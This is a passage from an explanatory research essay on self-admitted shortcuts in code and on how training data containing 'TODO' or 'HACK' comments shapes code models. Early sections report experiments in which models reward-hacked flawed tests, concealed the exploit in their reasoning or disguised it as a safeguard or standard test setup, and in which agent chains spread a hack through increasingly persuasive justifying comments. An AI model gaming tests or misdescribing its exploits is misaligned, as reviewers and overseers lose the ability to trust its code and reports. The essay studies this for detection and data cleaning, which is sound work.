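| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7% | 97.7% | 0.0% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0% | 20.3% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3% | 100.0% | 88.6% | 0.0% |

The models nearly always described the exploit when the prompt asked for hacking, as in inoculation prompting. When the prompt forbade hacking, they still hacked, but three of the four rarely described the exploit. The reward depended only on the flawed tests and the format of the reasoning, so concealing a hack did not increase it.

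The judge labels reasoning as leaving out the exploit whenever it reads like an ordinary attempt at the problem, even if it is generic filler. The label is therefore the counterpart of a silent bypass and doesn't prove that the model was trying to hide something. The judge may also have been slightly too strict. It found that the reasoning left out the exploit or gave it a false purpose in 30.1% of one model's hacks, while a person who read a sample of 150 of them put the figure at 24%.

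False purposes are harder to explain as filler. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave a false purpose in 61.2% of cases under a prompt which stated that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks. Typical examples are that the exploit is a safeguard against cheating or standard test setup. The model still identified the exploits as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions, and called them preventive mainly when asked about its own planned solution. The Meta researchers cite related work by Thaman, who found that models can present hacks as legitimate problem solving.

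Comments stay in the code for later readers, unlike reasoning, which normally isn't part of the finished program. The Meta researchers observed comments in chains of agents, where each agent read several passing solutions by the previous agent before writing its own. Only the first agent read solutions from a model that had learned to hack. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, one of the hacks became more common from agent to agent, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

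A simple formula shows why a persuasive excuse could matter. While hacks are still rare, their share among passing solutions is multiplied at each step by about

*R* = *kθ* / *u*,

where *k* is the number of solutions each agent reads, *θ* is the chance that it uses a hack after reading exactly one, and *u* is its chance of solving the problem properly without having read any. Suppose *k* is 5 and *u* is 0.4. If *θ* is 5%, *R* is about 0.6 and the hack dies out. If a good excuse raises *θ* to 10%, *R* is 1.25 and the hack spreads. These numbers are invented, but the researchers estimated that *R* was above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the solutions it read had comments justifying the hack.

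They also gave other models solutions from either the original hacker or the sixth agent in a Gemini chain. The table shows how often models given five solutions hacked after their first attempt failed and they received the error messages.

| Model | After reading the original hacker's solutions | After reading the sixth agent's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.0% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.8% | 82.8% |
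| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.6% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% | 36.2% |

The sixth agent's solutions came from chains in which the excuses had become more persuasive, but a much stronger model also wrote the code, so the comments may account for only part of the increase.

Nobody seems to have counted how often models call a faked pass temporary, with a phrase such as "for now". None of the Meta researchers' three categories covers the typical human comment either, in which a developer admits the code is bad and promises to replace it.

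### Does similar wording mean that the habit came from pretraining?

Coding agents' ordinary admissions resemble human ones in that they describe similar types of debt and give just as little guidance on how to fix it. The text beside reward hacks is much less like human comments, because a model can present an exploit as a safeguard instead of admitting that the code is bad, as a developer does by writing HACK.

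The words in an agent's TODO comment come from human text, but it is uncertain why the agent writes one when it takes a shortcut. It may have learned to do so from developers' comments in pretraining. It may also copy the style of comments already in the project, since an agent usually reads a project's files before it edits them. The user may have asked it to mark unfinished work, and the model's developers may have rewarded candour in later training.

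All of these would produce comments that look human, so the resemblance is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Suppose similar wording is 95% likely if the habit came from pretraining and 80% likely if it came from something else. Observing it then multiplies the odds in favour of pretraining by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which would raise a 50% belief to only about 54%.

Unfamiliar wording does not rule out pretraining as the source of an exploit either. In the Meta experiment, each model had the same pretraining under all three prompts. Only the prompt differed, yet Qwen2.5-Coder-7B openly described 98.7% of its hacks under one prompt and none under another. Reinforcement learning can therefore change what a model writes about an exploit even if the model first learned of the exploit in pretraining.

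The early Codex sample is better evidence that models can learn admissions from human code, because OpenAI trained that version of Codex to predict text and code, without rewarding it for passing tests. But it is a single example, and the admission is about an unfinished function rather than a bypassed check.

To find out why a model admits its shortcuts, researchers could give it the same failing build before and after its later training, both in a project full of TODO comments and in a copy without them. If the model admitted its shortcuts before the later training, even in the copy without comments, the habit would probably have come from pretraining. If it admitted them only in the project with comments, it would probably be imitating the surrounding files.

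## What should be done with these comments in training data?

Deleting only the comment from a function like the checksum example is probably the worst option, because the model still trains on the shortcut, but without the sign that something is wrong with it. Replacing the shortcut with its later fix is probably best where a fix exists, but usable fixes are rare. Nobody seems to have compared the options on admitted shortcuts, so the evidence comes from research on data cleaning in general and from experiments with labels.

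### Five treatments of the checksum function

The table shows five treatments of the invented example from earlier, in which 10,000 functions should verify a file. Of the 1,000 functions with an admission, 900 skip the check, and so do 100 of the other 9,000. The last two columns show what a model would write if it learned the resulting frequencies exactly.

| Treatment | What the model sees | Admitted bypasses per 1,000 functions | Silent bypasses per 1,000 functions |
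|---|---|---|---|
| Leave comment and code | The HACK line, then the line that returns unverified data | 90 | 10 |
| Delete only the comment | A function that reads a file and returns it, with no sign of a problem | 0 | 100 |
| Delete both | Nothing, because the whole function is gone | 0 | 11 |
| Turn the comment into a standard tag | The same tag before every admitted shortcut | 90, or 0 if a program blocks the tag | 10, or 11 if a program blocks the tag |
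| Replace the shortcut with its fix | The function with the checksum call restored | 0, if every shortcut has a fix | 10 |

Leaving the comments and code unchanged takes no work, and the model can learn to associate the comment with the missing check. But the model then skips the check as often as the developers did. Enkhbayar's model copied both the warnings and the insecure code, which suggests that this can happen in practice.

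Deleting both the comment and its code also removes good code. The shortcut in the checksum function is a missing line, so the only way to remove it is to delete the whole function, and in the example this also discards 100 sound functions with outdated comments. Deleting every file that contains an admission would discard far more, since Witte found admissions in 8.34% of the Java files in The Heap. The best support for deletion comes from Khalifa and colleagues, whose model cheated least and solved the most puzzles when they removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning. However, deletion removes only the shortcuts that developers admit, so it would achieve little if they admit few.

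A program can easily stop the finished model from writing a standard tag, but developers' admissions are harder to block because they are worded in many different ways. Experiments with quality tags in pretraining support this approach, but they used labels that a program had applied consistently. Here, the program would first have to find the admissions. Islam and colleagues tested five sizes of the language model Flan-T5 on this task, using comments in test code. The best result was 0.68 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, largely because many of the admissions contained keywords such as TODO.

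A tagging program can also repeat the same mistake many times. Witte's detection tool flagged the comment "regression assertion (captures the current behavior of the code)" more than 210,000 times in 17 files. Randoop, a program that generates tests, writes this comment above each assertion. Without Witte's manual inspection, a tagging program would have marked more than 210,000 working checks as shortcuts.

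### Why deleting only the comment is worse than it looks

As the earlier example showed, deleting the comments leaves the 900 bypasses unmarked, so the model can no longer distinguish them from careful code.

In *Are We Building on the Rock?*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a tool that cleans collections of functions paired with short descriptions. The tool discards any pair whose description contains TODO or FIXME. It also deletes comments inside functions but keeps the code.

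One of their examples is a function that reports the quality of a GPS signal, in which a developer had asked "TODO: Why is he using Math.round?" Cleaning removes the question but leaves the rounding. The tool would also remove the HACK line from the checksum function, because the line is inside the function. This is reasonable for training models that describe code, which is the tool's purpose, but a model that writes code would learn to return the unverified data.

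### Did removing "data smells" help or hurt?

Later writers give opposite accounts of a result from Shi and colleagues, who studied four collections, three of Java and one of Python. They defined 12 kinds of noise, including stray HTML tags, half-finished sentences, automatically generated code, duplicates and "under-development" comments such as TODOs. Depending on the collection, 31% to 66% of the code-comment pairs had at least one kind.

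They then trained three models to write descriptions, using the original data, the cleaned data, and a random sample of the original data the same size as the cleaned data. They scored each model by how much its descriptions overlapped with human-written ones in runs of up to four words. The cleaned data gave the best score in all 12 combinations of model and collection.

Witte cites this study both as evidence that removing such data can reduce performance and as evidence that removing it significantly improves performance. The second claim is correct. Shi and colleagues report average gains of 27%, 21% and 24% for the three models, but they understate the gains by dividing each one by the new score. Dividing by the old score, as is usual, gives about 40%, 27% and 35%.

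The result provides little evidence about admitted shortcuts. Under-development comments made up only 1.2% to 3.7% of the pairs, and this category also includes empty placeholders such as "Description of the Method". The researchers never removed the TODO comments alone. The largest gains came in the collection where the main problem was HTML tags. Every model was tested on cleaned data, so a model that had learned to write stray tags lost points.

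### Rewriting the code instead of deleting it

In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewrote poor code before training on it. They looked for code smells, which are patterns that suggest poor design but don't necessarily make a program fail, such as a function with 20 parameters. The analysis tool SonarQube found 203,180 smells of ten types in about 450,000 Python functions. Nearly two-thirds of the smells were names that broke naming conventions.

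The researchers used the language model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to rewrite the affected code, which removed 91.6% of the smells. They ran the tests of 50 projects before and after rewriting, and the tests still passed for 91.3% of the 15,994 rewrites, so roughly one in eleven changed what the code did.

They then fine-tuned three models on the original functions and on the cleaned ones. Each model wrote 1,000 functions from descriptions and separately filled in one missing line in each of 1,000 functions.

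| Model | Training data | Smells in the functions it wrote | Missing lines that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | No fine-tuning | 152 | 75.0% |
| | Original | 159 | 73.1% |
| | Cleaned | 62 | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | No fine-tuning | 137 | 73.0% |
| | Original | 167 | 66.4% |
| | Cleaned | 34 | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | No fine-tuning | 126 | 81.6% |
| | Original | 154 | 78.7% |
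| | Cleaned | 26 | 88.3% |

Better names account for much of the improvement, but the other smells also became rarer, falling for Qwen2.5-Coder from 55 with the original data to 11 with the cleaned data. This is stronger evidence than an earlier experiment by Siddiq and others, summarised in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025). Siddiq's team trained small models on three collections and found that the most frequent smells in the training data were also the most frequent in the models' code, but did not test whether one caused the other.

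A weakness of Xue and colleagues' experiment is that the cleaned functions have fewer smells than the originals but were also partly written by a language model. A third set of functions, rewritten by the same model without removing the smells, would have separated the two effects.

None of the ten smells is self-admitted technical debt. The closest is commented-out code, with 10,509 cases. The researchers removed all 1,100 cases in the 50 test projects, and the tests still passed every time, as expected, since comments don't run. Such cases could include a commented-out assertion. Deleting it would remove the last trace of the check but leave the bypass in place, and the tests would still pass.

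### Finding the later fix

A safer source of better code is the project's own history. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus examined The Stack v2, a public training collection with about 583 million distinct files. They searched an index of nearly all public projects for later versions of each file. About 17% of the files had a newer version, and 17% of those newer versions, or roughly 17 million, fixed a bug. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose training on the newer versions instead.

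If a programmer restored the checksum call a week after disabling it, this method could swap in the repaired function. But Jahanshahi and Mockus recognised fixes by keywords in commit messages, and Zampetti and colleagues found that developers mention the debt in only about 8% of the commits that remove a comment admitting it. The method also can't repair the 58% of files that nobody ever changed.

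In *Understanding the Effectiveness of LLMs in Automated Self-Admitted Technical Debt Repayment*, Sheikhaei, Tian and colleagues (2025) tracked comments admitting technical debt across every commit. When a developer deleted one, they saved the method as it was before and after. Most deletions did not produce a usable pair.

| What remains after each step | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| All admissions found | 1,607,408 | 2,672,485 |
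| A developer later deleted the comment | 1,059,299 | 1,847,392 |
| The comment has at least three words and is in or just above a method | 723,258 | 1,216,775 |
| The method still exists and its code changed | 288,007 | 423,915 |
| The method had no other admission before the change and has none after it | 171,825 | 275,883 |
| No duplicates, non-English characters or very long methods | 131,945 | 187,380 |
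| A language model judged that the change addressed the admission | 58,722 | 97,347 |

The last step matters because a method can change for many reasons. The researchers read 100 candidates in each language and judged that only 45 of the Python changes and 62 of the Java changes were repayments. In one of the others, a developer deleted a TODO about returning error messages, but the new code returned none. Among the sampled changes that the language model accepted, 83% of the Python ones and 93% of the Java ones were real repayments. If these rates hold for the full collection, about 10,000 of the Python pairs are still wrong.

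The checksum function could pass every step if a developer restored the call and deleted the comment in one commit. But only about 3.6% of the admissions in either language produced a usable pair. At that rate, fixes would replace about 33 of the 900 admitted bypasses in the example, and the model would still write about 87 per 1,000 functions, down from 90. Mining fixes can therefore supply good training examples but cannot clean a whole collection.

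### Can a model write the missing fix?

A language model might be able to repair shortcuts that no developer has repaired. Sheikhaei and colleagues used their pairs to test five models from 2024. Each model received the old method and its comment and had to write the new method. An answer was an *exact match* if it was identical to the developer's version, apart from comments, import statements and formatting. The best model, Gemma-2-9B, achieved this for 10.1% of the Python methods and 8.1% of the Java ones. A much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on the pairs came close, with 9.7% and 7.6%. Mastropaolo and colleagues got about 2% exact matches at best without extra training on other code changes, but they had only 5,039 Java pairs, many of which were not real repairs.

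Small repairs were much easier. For Gemma-2-9B, the match rate was about 21% for Python repairs that added at most two lines, but under 2% for longer ones. The Java rates were about 15% and 1%. Restoring the checksum call takes one line, so it counts as a small repair.

Exact matching counts a correct repair as a failure if it uses a different variable name. The researchers therefore also compared only the lines that changed, and the best models scored about 0.37 out of 1 in Python and 0.35 in Java. Comparing whole methods is misleading because most of a method stays the same. In 48 of 80 such comparisons, the old code with its comments deleted scored higher than the models' repairs. A model could therefore do well on this measure by deleting the HACK line and leaving the checksum unverified.

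The researchers also tested whether cleaner pairs make better training data. They fine-tuned one model on 1,391 pairs that had passed their stricter filters, and another on 1,391 random pairs from Mastropaolo's collection. The model trained on filtered pairs matched the developer's repair in about 24 of 386 test methods, and the other model did so in about 18. This is one of the few experiments that trained models only on admitted debt, but a difference of about six methods is too small to show whether the filtering helped. The experiment also tested how well models repair shortcuts rather than whether they take them.

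Current models would probably do much better than those from 2024, but restoring a bypassed check is awkward to automate. If the checksum still fails on CI, restoring the call will break the build again. A person or program that accepts only repairs that pass the tests would reject the correct repair.

### Using the comments to train a detector

Developers could also use the comments to train a classifier to find shortcuts that nobody admitted. The simplest method is to label each function by whether it has such a comment, delete the comments, and train the classifier to predict the labels from the remaining code. If the comments were left in, the classifier could score well just by looking for TODO.

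This label has the faults described earlier, so the classifier would tend to miss the kinds of shortcut that developers rarely admit.

Repayment pairs would give better labels because both versions come from the same method, so a classifier that compares them can't succeed by learning which projects or topics have more TODO comments. From the checksum pair, it could learn to suspect a function that receives an expected checksum and never uses it. The same pattern would appear in a bypass that no comment admits. Nobody seems to have built such a detector for bypassed checks, and the pairs still cover only shortcuts that somebody both admitted and repaired.

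### The case for keeping the comments

Deleting admissions from training data could also make the model less likely to flag its shortcuts. In the example, a model trained on the untouched data writes an admission beside 90 of every 100 bypasses, so a reviewer who searches for HACK would find most of them. A model trained on the same code without comments writes just as many bypasses, but the same search would find none.

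Honest notes about unfinished work are useful even when the code is acceptable for now. A reviewer who reads "TODO: re-enable" learns that something is turned off, and the next developer knows where to start. A model that never saw such notes might not write them. Its developers could encourage candour in later training, but this would take longer if the model did not already write such notes often.

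The evidence for this concern is indirect. Enkhbayar's model learned to write warnings from its fine-tuning data, which suggests that such data strongly affects the admissions a model writes. The result doesn't show what removing admissions from pretraining data would do, and a model might still learn from bug trackers, code reviews and ordinary prose to report problems.

A data preparer could combine these treatments by keeping the developer's comment, adding a tag before the function, and blocking only the tag when the model writes code. The tag would give the model a consistent signal to avoid, and the model could still write "skip for now" when it does skip something. This might fail if the comment alone triggers the shortcut, as it did in the earlier example.

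If a later version of the code restores the skipped check, whoever prepares the training data could keep both versions, including the earlier one's comment admitting the skip. The model would then see what developers do when they keep a promise to add the check, which a single copy of a project rarely shows.
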